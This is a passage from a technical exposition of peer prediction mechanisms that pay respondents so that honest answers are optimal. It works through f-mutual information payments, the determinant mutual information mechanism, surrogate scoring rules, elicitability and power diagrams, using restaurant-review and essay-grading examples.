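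These measures also discourage partial effort. If Alice visits half the restaurants and says "yes" about the rest, her Shannon payment is 0.0079, less than half of the 0.0188 she would get for visiting them all. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that in such cases a payment based on f-mutual information is never more than a proportional share. So if each visit takes the same effort, she does best by visiting all the restaurants or none.

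### Which quantities a finite batch can estimate

The designer sees only answers and not their probabilities, so Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanism counts how often each pair of answers occurs in the batch and pays the f-mutual information of the resulting table. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honesty is a dominant strategy when the number of questions is infinite.

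With few questions, the mechanism can pay more for random answers than for honest ones. Suppose there are two restaurants and the measure is Shannon information. The plug-in estimate is ln 2 = 0.69 if Alice and Bob each give one "yes" and one "no", and zero otherwise. If both are honest, the probability of the nonzero estimate is 2 × (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.165. If Alice tosses a coin for each restaurant while Bob stays honest, it rises to 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875, so she earns more on average.

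The estimate may be noisy as long as its average is exactly right, which makes it an unbiased estimator. There is a simple test for whether one exists. A quantity has an unbiased estimator from d tasks, valid for every U, if and only if it is a polynomial of degree at most d in the entries of U. (When respondents lie, the distribution of their reports takes the place of U.)

Kong's 2021 paper proves the "if" part by constructing the estimator. For the term U(yes, yes) × U(no, no), the designer pays 1 if both respondents say "yes" on the first task and both say "no" on the second, and 0 otherwise. The tasks are independent, so the expected payment is the product of the two probabilities. Every polynomial of degree d is a sum of such terms, each with a coefficient and at most d factors, so the designer can estimate each term from d tasks and add up the results.

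The "only if" part uses an observation from Schoenebeck and Yu. An estimator that uses d tasks assigns a number to each sequence of d answer pairs, and the probability of each sequence is a product of d entries of U. The estimator's expected value is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by its assigned number, so it is a polynomial in the entries of U of degree at most d. If it equals the desired quantity for every U, that quantity must be a polynomial too.

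Shannon information fails this test. If Alice and Bob always agree, and both think "yes" with probability p, their Shannon information is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The slope of this curve grows without limit as p approaches zero, which cannot happen with a polynomial. Total variation fails because it has a kink where a correlation changes from positive to negative. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that, with three or more answer options, the only twice-differentiable functions f whose measures pass are straight lines, and those measures are always zero.

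The test also explains why Correlated Agreement needs only two tasks when the designer knows the signs. Knowing the signs removes the absolute values from the total variation, leaving a polynomial of degree two.

### Learning how to score

Schoenebeck and Yu found a way to approximate mutual information that can't overpay on average. For Shannon information, it relies on the following inequality, which holds for any positive numbers r(x, y):

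1 + Σ U(x, y) ln r(x, y) − Σ V(x, y) r(x, y) ≤ I

Each term U ln r − V r is largest when r = U/V, and at that point the left-hand side equals I. A formula of this kind, which expresses a quantity as a maximum, is called variational. The mechanism turns it into a payment:

1. The designer sets aside some tasks for learning, and uses the reports on them to estimate the ratio r for every pair of answers.
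2. From the remaining tasks, the designer picks a bonus task and two penalty tasks, as in Correlated Agreement.
3. Each respondent receives 1 + ln r for their answers on the bonus task, minus r for Alice's answer on her penalty task paired with Bob's on his.

Other choices of f lead to other scores, and total variation leads back to Correlated Agreement.

A poor estimate of r can only lower the expected payment. Even if respondents lie in a way that makes the ratios hard to learn, their expected payment is at most the mutual information of their reports, which is at most that of their signals. If the ratios are learned accurately enough, honest respondents expect a payment within some ε of the mutual information of their signals, so lying gains them at most ε. The plug-in estimate doesn't limit the expected payment in this way, which is why Alice could profit from tossing coins.

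Schoenebeck and Yu show that when the ratios are estimated by counting answers, the number of tasks needed is at most on the order of max(C², log(1/δ))/(α⁴ε²), where δ is the probability that the learning fails. They assume every pair of answers that can occur has probability above 2α. In the restaurant table, α can be at most just under 0.05, so 1/α⁴ is more than 160,000. Smaller batches may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

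The number of questions falls to the order of log(1/δ)/ε² if the designer can restrict the ideal scores to a simple enough family of functions. This works even for continuous answers. In Schoenebeck and Yu's example, two drivers report their daily commute times on the same route. If the times and the drivers' deviations from them follow normal distributions, the ideal Shannon score is a quadratic function of the two reports.

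With many respondents, a machine-learning classifier can supply the ratio r. The classifier predicts Alice's report from everyone else's, and r is the probability it gives to her actual report divided by the overall frequency of that report. This helps when only a few respondents make an effort, because a randomly chosen peer's report would then usually be useless.

### Correcting for a peer's errors

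For yes/no questions that have a true answer, Liu and Chen (2018) tried to reproduce the payment a respondent would receive if the designer could check the answer (*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*).

Suppose, as in the Bayesian Truth Serum example, that 90% of diners like a good restaurant and 50% like a mediocre one. Alice should earn $1 for identifying the type correctly and nothing otherwise. She is 75% sure that a restaurant is good after a good meal, and 75% sure that it is mediocre after a bad one, so honesty would be her best strategy. The designer knows only what Bob says and how often diners like each type. If Alice reports "good", let her earn a when Bob says "yes" and b when he says "no". Her average payment is correct if

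0.9a + 0.1b = 1 (when the restaurant is good)

0.5a + 0.5b = 0 (when it is mediocre)

The solution is a = 1.25 and b = −1.25. The same method gives −0.25 and 2.25 for a report of "mediocre". Liu and Chen call such a formula a surrogate scoring rule. It requires Alice's and Bob's errors to be independent given the true type. It also requires Bob's answer to carry some information about the truth, since otherwise the equations have no solution.

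Usually the designer doesn't know how often peers err or lie. Liu and Chen's Dominant Truth Serum estimates this from the reports of three respondents on each task. The frequencies with which one respondent, two respondents and all three say "yes" give three equations in three unknowns, which are the share of good restaurants and the two error rates. The equations have two solutions, which differ only in which type is called "good" and which "mediocre", so the designer must know which type is more common to pick the right one.

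The estimated error rates include the effect of any lying by the peers, so Alice's expected payment depends only on how well her own reports match the truth. Honesty is her dominant strategy as long as the peers' reports remain informative. The estimates are accurate only if there are many tasks in total, though each respondent may answer just a couple of them. Liu and Chen found that, on seven sets of human judgements, the resulting scores ranked reports much like scores based on the true answers.

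### What an approximate guarantee leaves open

None of these mechanisms has an exact guarantee with finitely many tasks unless the designer has further knowledge. Kong's 2019 paper compares most of their approximate guarantees. The table below omits constant factors and uses the more detailed counts where they exist.

| Mechanism | Kind of truthfulness | Tasks for an (ε, δ) guarantee |
|---|---|---|
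| Correlated Agreement, with estimated signs | Informed | C³ log(1/δ)/ε² |
| Plug-in mutual information | Dominant | No bound proved |
| Learned scores, from counts | Strong | max(C², log(1/δ))/(α⁴ε²) |
| Dominant Truth Serum (yes/no questions only) | Dominant | log(1/δ)/ε² |

Under an (ε, δ) guarantee, the answers used for learning may be unrepresentative with probability up to δ, and the guarantee then doesn't limit how much an agent can gain by lying. Otherwise, an agent may still gain up to ε by lying. When expected payments can't exceed M, Schoenebeck and Yu combine ε and δ into a single error of ε + Mδ.

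How small ε must be depends on the lie. With learned Shannon scores, any ε below 0.0188 ensures that honest diners earn more than those who always say "yes", provided the learning goes well. But a labeller who writes "ape" for monkeys loses only 0.0036, so ε must be below that to rule out a profit from the lie, and the factor 1/ε² alone is then about 77,000. Raising the pay doesn't help, because it multiplies ε by the same amount. For any ε, some lies reduce the liar's payment by less than ε, such as misreporting one opinion in a million. In some populations the signals are so weakly related that even the full honest payment is smaller than ε.

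### The open question in 2019

More data could shrink these errors, but nobody knew whether a different mechanism could eliminate them with a finite batch. Kong wrote in 2019 that the question "may have a negative result, even with full prior knowledge". Knowing U isn't enough for dominant truthfulness, because the distribution of the reports also depends on Bob's strategy, which the designer doesn't know. If both respondents are honest, a payment of ln(U/V) for a single pair of answers exactly equals the Shannon information on average. But if Bob reverses his answers, the same formula can reward Alice for reversing hers.

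Kong identified the lack of a polynomial form as the main technical reason earlier detail-free mechanisms needed infinitely many tasks. A polynomial measure would remove this obstacle if it obeyed the data processing inequality and paid strictly more for honest answers than for uninformative ones. None of the measures then in use met all these conditions.

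## The determinant mechanism: exact guarantees from 2C questions (2019–2020)

The determinant of U, once squared, meets all these conditions. Kong introduced it for this purpose in 2019, and calls its absolute value, |det U|, the determinant mutual information (DMI) of the two signals. For a yes/no question,

det U = U(yes, yes) × U(no, no) − U(yes, no) × U(no, yes)

which comes to 0.0375 in the restaurant example. With two options, this is the ordinary covariance of the two opinions, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. It is also the Delta entry for "yes" and "yes". With C options, the determinant adds up products of C entries of U, where each product takes one entry from every row and every column, and half of the products carry a minus sign. It is zero when the signals are independent, because the rows of U are then multiples of one another.

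DMI isn't a polynomial, because the absolute value creates a kink wherever the determinant changes sign. But its square is a polynomial of degree 2C, as Kong (2021) points out, so the square has an unbiased estimator that uses 2C tasks. Kong's mechanism is a particularly simple estimator of this kind.

### The payment rule

The mechanism works as follows for two respondents:

1. Alice and Bob answer the same T tasks, where T is at least 2C. They receive the tasks in independent random orders and don't communicate.
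2. Without looking at the reports, the designer divides the tasks into two parts of at least C tasks each.
3. For each part, the designer draws up a C × C table that counts how often each pair of reports occurs.
4. Alice and Bob each receive the product of the two tables' determinants.

With more respondents, each one receives the sum of these products over all her peers. They don't all have to answer the same questions, as long as each shares at least 2C questions with every peer who counts towards her payment.

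Kong illustrates the rule with 11 yes/no questions on which two respondents tend to disagree. The determinants of the two tables are −6 and −4, so each respondent receives the product, 24. Consistent disagreement therefore pays as well as consistent agreement.

In the smallest case, Alice and Bob review four restaurants, and each part contains two of them. A part's determinant is 1 if they agree on both restaurants and say "yes" to one and "no" to the other. It is −1 if they disagree on both and each says "yes" once, and 0 otherwise. If either of them gives the same answer to both restaurants in a part, that part's determinant is therefore 0, and so is the payment.

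### Why lying cannot raise the payment

If Alice plays the strategy A and Bob plays B, their reports follow the distribution A U Bᵀ. The determinant of a product of square matrices is the product of their determinants, so

|det(A U Bᵀ)| = |det A| × |det U| × |det B|

For a yes/no question, det A is the probability that Alice says "yes" when she thinks "yes", minus the probability that she says "yes" when she thinks "no". It is 1 if she is honest, −1 if she reverses every answer, and 0 if her answer doesn't depend on what she thinks.

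With any number of options, the absolute value of a strategy's determinant is at most 1. It equals the volume of the slanted box whose edges are the columns of the matrix, and this volume can't exceed the product of the edges' lengths. Each column lists probabilities that sum to 1, so their squares sum to at most 1, and no edge is longer than 1. The volume reaches 1 only if every edge has length 1 and all the edges are perpendicular. Alice then always gives the same report for the same signal and different reports for different signals, so her strategy is a relabelling. Kong proves the bound by induction on the number of options.

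Suppose for now that the mechanism pays a positive multiple of DMI² on average. Honesty then maximises Alice's expected payment whatever Bob does, because she controls only det A and honesty gives it the largest possible absolute value. If Bob is honest and det U isn't zero, every strategy other than a relabelling pays her strictly less, so the mechanism is dominantly truthful. It is also informed truthful, because no strategies can raise the product above |det U|, and uninformative strategies earn nothing.

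Alice can also relabel her answers on her own without losing anything, which she can't do under Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism. A lemma in Kong's 2026 paper shows that this tie between relabelling and honesty is unavoidable in a detail-free mechanism that makes honesty dominant. The reason is much the same as for the two towns. If reversing her answers cost Alice money in one population, it would earn her money in the population whose table has its rows exchanged. So the determinant mechanism is strongly truthful only if the exception for relabellings also covers respondents who use different relabellings from each other.

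The mechanism severely penalises merging answers. In the animal example, det U is 0.0021. If Alice writes "ape" for both apes and monkeys, her strategy matrix has a row of zeros, so her expected payment falls to zero. The same lie costs her nothing under Correlated Agreement and less than 2% of her payment under Shannon information. Shnayder and colleagues showed that rules that score one pair of answers at a time can't penalise both merging and swapping here. The determinant, which multiplies counts from different tasks, penalises merging, but swapping still pays as much as honesty.

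Smaller lies reduce Alice's payment by less. If she writes "ape" for one monkey in ten, the determinant of her strategy is 0.9, and she keeps 81% of her expected payment. This percentage doesn't depend on U or on Bob's strategy. Kong calls this property relative invariance, and Shannon information doesn't have it.

### Why counting gives the right average

The designer sees only counts, so the proof must also relate the determinant of a count table to det U. Let M be the count table for one part, and m the number of tasks in that part.

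For a yes/no question, M(yes, yes) × M(no, no) is the number of ways to pick one task on which both respondents said "yes" and another on which both said "no". There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different tasks. Tasks are independent, so each pair fits this description with probability U(yes, yes) × U(no, no). (If the respondents lie, the distribution of their reports replaces U.) The same argument applies to the other product in the determinant. Subtracting one expected value from the other gives

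E[det M] = m(m − 1) det U

The argument for C options is the same. Each product in the determinant takes one entry from every row, so it counts the ways to pick C tasks whose reports fall in C particular cells. No task can fall in two cells, so the C tasks are all different. There are m(m − 1)…(m − C + 1) ordered choices of C different tasks, and this factor is the same for every product. Therefore

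E[det M] = m(m − 1)…(m − C + 1) det U

If m is less than C, there aren't enough tasks to choose from, so the determinant is always zero. Each part therefore needs at least C tasks, and the whole batch needs at least 2C.

Dividing the determinant of the table of counts by the number of ordered choices, m(m − 1)…(m − C + 1), gives an unbiased estimate of det U. Kong warns against dividing each count by m instead, which divides the determinant by m^C. This gives an unbiased estimate of each entry of U, but the counts in a table aren't independent of one another, so the resulting estimate of det U is too small on average. With two tasks per part, it averages half of det U.

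*Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) gives a shorter proof of the same result, which also makes it clearer what earns money. It uses a standard identity, the Cauchy–Binet formula, to write the determinant of a count table as a sum over all groups of C tasks in the part. A group contributes 0 unless Alice and Bob each used every answer option exactly once in it. If they did, it contributes 1 when an even number of swaps turns Alice's sequence of answers into Bob's, and −1 when an odd number does. With the minimum number of tasks, each part is a single group, so its determinant is −1, 0 or 1 for any number of options.

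### Why the tasks are in two parts

One part's determinant has the right size on average, but its sign depends on whether the respondents' opinions align and whether their strategies do. If the designer paid Alice that determinant alone and Bob reversed his answers, Alice would have to reverse hers to earn a positive amount.

Squaring a single determinant removes the sign but lets Alice profit from tossing coins. With two restaurants, the squared determinant is 1 whenever Alice and Bob each say "yes" once and "no" once. The plug-in estimate of Shannon information is positive in exactly the same cases, so it has the same problem.

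The average of a square generally exceeds the square of the average, and the difference is larger when the quantity varies more. Two separate parts avoid this excess. They have no tasks in common, so their determinants are independent, and the average of the product is the product of the averages. If the parts contain m₁ and m₂ tasks, the expected payment is

a₁a₂(det U)², where a₁ = m₁(m₁ − 1)…(m₁ − C + 1) and a₂ = m₂(m₂ − 1)…(m₂ − C + 1)

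This is the positive multiple of DMI² that the incentive proof requires. The designer can divide the payment by a₁a₂ and by the number of peers to keep its expected value the same for batches of different sizes.

This completes the proof that 2C tasks are enough for an exact guarantee.

### Payments for four restaurants

With four restaurants, a₁ and a₂ are both 2, so honest diners expect 4 × 0.0375² = 0.005625 points, or about half a cent at $1 per point. This is the square of the 0.075 points they would expect from Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, because each part's determinant also averages 0.075. The table shows what happens under other strategies.

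| Alice | Bob | det A × det B | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1 | 0.005625 |
| Flips 10% of her answers at random | Honest | 0.8 | 0.0036 |
| Flips 10% at random | Flips 10% at random | 0.64 | 0.0023 |
| Visits half the restaurants and says "yes" about the rest | Honest | 0.5 | 0.0014 |
| Always "yes" | Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every answer | Honest | −1 | 0.005625 |
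| Reverses every answer | Reverses every answer | 1 | 0.005625 |

The expected payment is proportional to the square of the value in the third column. Someone who makes half the visits therefore earns a quarter of the honest payment, compared with about 42% under Shannon information.

These amounts are small partly because Alice and Bob's opinions are only weakly related. The largest possible value of |det U| is (1/C)ᶜ, which respondents reach if they always agree and give every answer equally often. For a yes/no question this is 1/4, so no one can expect more than 25 cents from four questions.

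### How far one payment can stray from the average

When Alice and Bob are both honest, a part's determinant is 1 with probability 2 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.12 and −1 with probability 2 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.045. The payment is the product of two such determinants, so Alice receives $1 in 1.6% of batches, owes $1 in 1.1%, and receives nothing in 97.3%. The standard deviation is about 0.165, or about 29 times the mean.

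To pay an average of $1 per batch, the designer would have to multiply every payment by 178. Alice would then occasionally owe $178. Adding $178 to every payment would prevent this, but only $1 of the average $179 payment would depend on the answers.

Waiving the negative payments would remove the incentive to be honest. If Alice tosses a coin for each restaurant while Bob is honest, she has a 1.8% chance of receiving $1, slightly higher than if she were honest. She also has a 1.8% chance of owing $1, and honesty earns her more on average only because it makes losses less likely.

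More questions make the payment less noisy. The next table covers the same honest diners when the designer splits the batch into equal halves.

| Questions | Standard deviation as a multiple of the mean |
|---|---|
| 4 | 29 |
| 20 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 |

It takes about 150 questions for the standard deviation of a payment to fall to the size of its mean. With the minimum of four questions, a single payment is almost no evidence of who was honest.

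Much of this noise arises because the designer doesn't know whether Alice's and Bob's opinions are positively or negatively correlated. If the designer knew the correlation was positive, the mechanism could pay the average of the two determinants instead of their product. With four questions, the standard deviation would then be only 3.8 times the mean. But this version would penalise an honest Alice whenever Bob reversed his answers.

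The problem grows with the number of answer options. Suppose two people rate products from one to five stars, always agree, and use each rating equally often. With the minimum of ten questions, they earn $1 if all five ratings appear in both parts, which happens in about one batch in 680, and nothing otherwise.

Part of the noise comes from the arbitrary division of the tasks. If Alice and Bob agree on "yes" about two restaurants and on "no" about the other two, they earn $1 when each part contains one restaurant of each kind, and nothing when the designer puts both "yes" restaurants in the same part. Aznag and colleagues remove this noise by averaging over all possible divisions, which leaves the expected payment unchanged.

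### Ranking respondents without the true answers

Kong also uses the payments to find out whose answers are better. In her example, students grade essays as "good", "okay" or "fail". Each essay has a true grade that would be expensive to obtain, and the students' reports are independent given that grade. Kong defines the quality of a student's reports as the squared DMI between the reports and the true grades. She proves that if at least three students have nonzero quality, the difference between any two students' expected payments is proportional to the difference in their quality. The designer can therefore rank students by expected payment without knowing the true grades.

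The proof rests on relative invariance. Suppose again that five restaurants in eight are good and three in eight are mediocre, and that Alice and Bob each like 90% of the good ones and 50% of the mediocre ones. The true type plays the role of a signal, and Alice's opinion is a garbled version of it, with determinant 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Bob's is the same. The determinant of their joint table then splits into three factors:

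det U = 0.4 × (5/8 × 3/8) × 0.4 = 0.0375

The first two factors give the DMI between Alice's opinions and the truth, which is 0.094, so her quality is 0.0088. The last factor depends only on Bob, so using him as the peer multiplies everyone's quality by the same number and doesn't change their order, however inaccurate he is.

Carol, a third respondent, also likes 90% of the good restaurants but only 30% of the mediocre ones. Her quality is 0.0198. With four questions, Alice and Bob each expect 1.8 cents in total from their two peers, while Carol expects 2.5 cents. Alice and Carol earn the same amount from each other, so the designer can only distinguish them by their payments from Bob. The theorem requires three informative respondents because every pair needs a third person whose answers carry some information.

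Quality in this sense differs from accuracy. Someone who calls every restaurant good is right 62.5% of the time in this example but has a quality of zero, while someone who is right about 55% of the good restaurants and 55% of the mediocre ones has a positive quality. A respondent who always mistakes each type for the other ranks as highly as one who never makes a mistake, so the designer must still find out which label means what.

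The ranking holds for expected payments, and Kong gives a bound on how many questions make it reliable in a single batch. With n respondents, a normalised payment (one divided by a₁a₂ and by the number of peers) lies within α of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ if

T ≥ 4C / (1 − (1 − x)^(1/C)), where x = α²δ / (3(C! + 1)(n − 1)κ)

Here κ is the largest permanent of any pair's joint table. The permanent is the same sum of products as the determinant, but without the minus signs. To rank two respondents correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, the designer sets α to half the gap between their expected normalised payments and replaces δ with δ/2 in the formula. When α is small, the required number of questions grows roughly as 1/α².

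The bound is very loose. It requires nearly six billion questions to rank Carol above Alice with 95% probability, while a normal approximation based on the actual variance of the payments suggests that roughly 600 would be enough. The bound does show that ranking, unlike the guarantee of truthfulness, depends on how far apart two people are.

Later work showed that the determinant is, in one sense, the only choice for this purpose. *Data Reliability Scoring* (2025) considers a designer who wants to know which of several datasets is closest to the truth, and who has other observations that depend on the truth in an unknown way. For example, the designer could use blood tests to assess the diagnoses that a hospital reports to an insurer. Chen, Feng and colleagues score each dataset by the volume of the box spanned by vectors that record how often each reported value occurs with each observation.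 They prove that, up to scaling, this is the only score whose ranking stays the same whatever the relationship between the observations and the truth. They also prove that no score can always rank datasets by their number of errors, even given the exact joint distribution of reports and observations.

The same property is useful in machine learning, where the labels used to train a classifier often contain mistakes. Peking University's *Determinant based Mutual Information* explains that if these mistakes are independent of the classifier's output, they multiply every classifier's DMI with the true labels by the same factor. With enough data, the classifier that scores best against the flawed labels would therefore also score best against the correct ones.

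### When the determinant is zero or undefined

Kong gives this example of related opinions whose determinant is zero. Each answer has an overall frequency of one third:

| U | Bob: 1 | Bob: 2 | Bob: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: 1** | 3/18 | 1/18 | 2/18 |
| **Alice: 2** | 1/18 | 3/18 | 2/18 |
| **Alice: 3** | 2/18 | 2/18 | 2/18 |

The determinant is zero because the third row is the average of the first two. Alice's forecast of Bob's answer still differs for each of her three signals, which is all that Schoenebeck and Yu's learned scores require. But under the determinant mechanism, her expected payment is zero whatever strategy she uses, so she has no reason to answer honestly or even to form an opinion.

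This can happen in ordinary circumstances. Suppose again that restaurants are either good or mediocre, and that two diners' opinions are related only through the restaurant's type. Then U is a weighted sum of two tables, one for each type, and the rows of each table are multiples of one another. Such a sum has at most two independent rows, so its determinant is zero for any question with three or more options. The mechanism would give these diners a reason to answer a yes/no question honestly, but no reason to give honest ratings from one to five stars.

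Peking University describes such cases as the biggest limitation of DMI, and suggests grouping the answers into a few categories before computing the determinant. This can make the expected payment positive again, but some of the guarantees no longer hold. For example, if the designer counts four and five stars as the same answer, respondents lose nothing by reporting one instead of the other.

The respondents must also choose from the same number of options, because only square tables have determinants. If Alice rates restaurants from one to five stars and Bob answers "yes" or "no", the mechanism can't pay them. Kong listed this limitation as a weakness in 2019 and proved in 2026 that it isn't specific to determinants. The guarantee also relies on consistent strategies, although Frongillo showed that honesty is still a best reply for someone who reads the whole batch before answering, if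 her peers use consistent strategies.

The mechanism also assumes that respondents' private opinions come in the same C categories as the answers. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe study what happens when opinions are finer than that in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025). In their model, an opinion is a number, such as how good a grader thinks an essay is, but the only possible reports are "high" and "low". The designer announces a threshold, and graders are supposed to report "high" for every essay they rate above it.

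Suppose the threshold is so strict that few essays pass. If an essay she is grading falls just short, a grader still thinks it is better than most, so she considers her peer more likely than usual to report "high" and does better by reporting "high" herself. If graders like her do this, the threshold graders actually use falls, and the same reasoning applies to essays just below the new one.

Frongillo and colleagues derive the same equilibrium condition for Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism and for the four-question determinant mechanism. At an equilibrium threshold, a grader whose opinion lies exactly on the threshold must think her peer is exactly as likely as usual to report "high". When opinions follow a normal distribution, the median is the only such threshold, apart from the case where graders report the same thing for every essay. Graders then end up giving "high" to half of the essays,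 whatever standard the designer announced.

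## Limits on which properties of a belief can be elicited (2008–2021)

If graders drift away from a threshold the designer announced, the designer has asked a question that the payments can't incentivize them to answer truthfully. A separate line of work studies which questions payments can elicit truthful answers to. It began with an easier setting, where the true outcome eventually becomes known.

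### When the outcome becomes known

Suppose Alice forecasts how many stars, from zero to two, a critic will give a restaurant, and the review appears a month later. The designer wants to know a property of her belief, which is a single number that summarises it, such as its mean or variance. A property is elicitable if some payment rule makes its true value her unique best report, whatever she believes.

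The mean of a belief is elicitable. If Alice reports r and the critic gives y stars, the designer deducts (r − y)² from a fixed fee. The expected deduction is the variance of her belief plus (r − mean)², so she does best by reporting the mean.

The variance isn't elicitable. If Alice is certain of the critic's rating, whether zero stars or two, the variance is 0. If she thinks the two ratings are equally likely, the variance is 1. For her to answer honestly when she is certain, a report of 0 must pay more than a report of 1 whichever of the two ratings the critic gives. But then 0 also pays more on average when she thinks they are equally likely, even though the honest answer is 1.

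The same argument rules out any property that has the same value for two beliefs but a different value for a mixture of them. In *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017) credit this test to a 2008 paper by Lambert, Pennock and Shoham.

There are ways to get the variance indirectly. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) describes asking for two numbers, the mean and the mean of the square, and computing the variance from them. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues instead ask only for the variance but score it against two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, deducting

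(r − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)²

Half the squared difference between two independent draws equals the variance on average, so this rule elicits the variance for the same reason that the simpler rule elicits the mean. The earlier objection no longer applies, because someone who thinks zero and two are equally likely expects to see one of each half the time, while someone who is certain of either value never expects to.

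*Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) shows that a second outcome is enough to elicit the Gini deviation, which is half the average distance between two draws. But Casalaina-Martin and colleagues prove that it isn't enough for the fourth central moment, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean.

### Power diagrams

In peer prediction, Bob's report takes the place of the outcome, and Alice chooses her report from a short list. Let p(y) be the probability she assigns to Bob reporting y, and let M(x, y) be her payment when she reports x and he reports y. Her expected payment for reporting x is Σ p(y)M(x, y), and she picks the x that maximizes it. The payment table therefore divides her possible beliefs into regions, one for each report, according to which report pays best in expectation. Honesty is her best reply if, for each signal x, every belief she might hold after seeing x lies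 in the region for x.

Under Miller and colleagues' payments for the restaurant example, the regions meet where Alice gives Bob a 70% chance of saying "yes", halfway between the two forecasts of 80% and 60%. She picks whichever forecast is nearer to her belief. Dividing a space according to the nearest of several points gives a Voronoi diagram. A power diagram is a more general version in which each point, called a site, also has a weight. A belief p belongs to the cell x for which

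‖p − vˣ‖² − w(x)

is smallest, where vˣ is the site, w(x) is its weight and ‖·‖² is a sum of squares. Increasing a weight enlarges the cell. The borders remain straight, and each is perpendicular to the line between the two sites it separates.

As Frongillo and Witkowski (2017), in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction*, proved, every payment table produces a power diagram, and every power diagram comes from some payment table. The proof takes one line of algebra. Let the site vˣ be the row M(x, ·) of the payment table, and let w(x) be the sum of its squares. Then

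‖p − vˣ‖² − w(x) = ‖p‖² − 2 Σ p(y)M(x, y)

The first term on the right is the same for every report, so Alice's belief lies in the cell for the report that pays her most. Conversely, the payments M(x, y) = vˣ(y) − ½‖vˣ‖² + ½w(x) reproduce any given diagram.

With a single question, a strictly truthful mechanism exists exactly when some power diagram puts the beliefs that can follow different signals into different cells. The designer doesn't need to know U precisely. Miller and colleagues' payments work for any Alice who gives Bob more than a 70% chance of saying "yes" after a good meal and less than 70% after a bad one. In the earlier example of a designer with the wrong U, the payments put the border at 50%, so Alice's belief of 60% after a bad meal fell on the wrong side.

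With three or more answers there are many ways to draw the borders. Suppose "ape", "monkey" and "leopard" have overall frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that after seeing a photograph Alice gives Bob a 41%, 35% and 24% chance of reporting them. Three single-question mechanisms from the literature would get three different reports from her:

| Mechanism | Payment | Alice picks the answer with the highest | Her report |
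|---|---|---|---|
| Output Agreement | 1 for a match | probability | ape |
| Shadowing Method | Quadratic score of a forecast that shifts the overall frequencies slightly towards her report | probability minus frequency | monkey |
| 1/p Mechanism | 1 divided by the answer's frequency, for a match | probability divided by frequency | leopard |

Each mechanism is truthful only if the signal Alice saw is the one in its third column. Frongillo and Witkowski prove that, if the designer knows only that this condition holds, the only other payments that work come from multiplying all of the mechanism's payments by a positive number or adding an amount that depends only on Bob's report. With three answers, this is because the borders are perpendicular to the lines between sites, so choosing one site and its distance from a second determines the third's position.

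No payment rule can elicit truthful answers to some reasonable-sounding questions. Suppose the designer wants Alice to report "ape" if she gives it more than a 50% chance, and otherwise whichever of "monkey" and "leopard" she thinks likelier. The beliefs for each answer form a convex region with straight borders. Along the border where "ape" has a 50% chance, its expected payment must equal that of "monkey" on one half and that of "leopard" on the other. Expected payments are linear in her belief, so both ties extend along the whole line, and "monkey" and "leopard" must tie there too. They must also tie wherever Alice thinks them equally likely. A linear difference that is zero on two crossing lines is zero everywhere, so the payments can't separate the two answers. Frongillo and Witkowski note that a power diagram can't contain a T-shaped junction like this one.

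The equivalence with power diagrams comes from the setting with known outcomes, where *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) proved it for properties with finitely many values. Checking by hand whether a set of regions forms a power diagram can be hard, but *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) gives a linear programming test.

### What more questions add

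Suppose the designer doesn't know whether Alice and Bob live in the town of the running example or in one where U has rows (0.30, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.30). Alice believes Bob has a 60% chance of saying "yes" if she had a bad meal in the first town or a good meal in the second. A single-question mechanism would have to put this same belief in two different cells, so no such mechanism exists.

Bob's answers about other restaurants help, because he likes 75% of them in the first town and 50% in the second. If the border can move to Bob's overall frequency of "yes", then 60% falls below it in the first town and above it in the second, as it should.

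In *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) describe the designer's knowledge as a set of possible true distributions. A piece of information is elicitable if a single payment rule is strictly truthful for every distribution in the set.

Zheng and colleagues' fullest result concerns scoring mechanisms, which pay for each of Alice's reports separately and add up the payments. The payment for one report may depend on all of Bob's reports, but not on Alice's other reports. Every strictly truthful mechanism they knew of has this form. The determinant mechanism doesn't, but it isn't strictly truthful, because Alice earns as much by relabelling her reports as by reporting honestly. They also show that assuming consistent strategies doesn't change what scoring mechanisms can elicit.

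When the possible reports are finite in number, a scoring mechanism exists exactly when two conditions hold for each respondent:

1. For each possible distribution u of Bob's reports, some power diagram puts the beliefs that can follow different signals into different cells.
2. The sites and weights of these diagrams are linear in the probabilities of Bob's possible sequences of reports on the other T − 1 tasks. (This applies when the diagram is written in an equivalent form, where p belongs to the cell with the smallest Σ p(y)vˣ(y) − w(x).)

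The second condition comes from how the designer learns about u. Alice's signal for one restaurant gives her no information about Bob's answers on the others, so she averages her payment over all the sequences he might report there. This average is linear in the probabilities of those sequences, and each probability is a product of T − 1 entries of u. The diagram is therefore fixed when there is only one question. With two, its parameters can change linearly with u, and each extra question allows a polynomial one degree higher. Conversely, if suitable diagrams exist, the coefficients in their formulas supply the payments.

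Correlated Agreement is an example with two questions. After signal i, the difference between Alice's belief and Bob's overall frequencies is row i of the Delta matrix divided by P(i). A designer who knows the signs of Delta can therefore use them as the parameters of the diagram. The site for report x is row x of the sign matrix with its signs reversed, and the weight is chosen so that Alice's expected payment is

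Σ sign(x, y) · [p(y) − u(y)]

This is largest when the signs in row x match the signs of the differences, as they do when x is Alice's true signal. If no two rows of signs are the same, every other report gives a smaller value. The formula is linear in u, and the theorem turns it into payments. As in Correlated Agreement, Alice receives the score of her report against Bob's on the same task, minus its score against his report on the other task.

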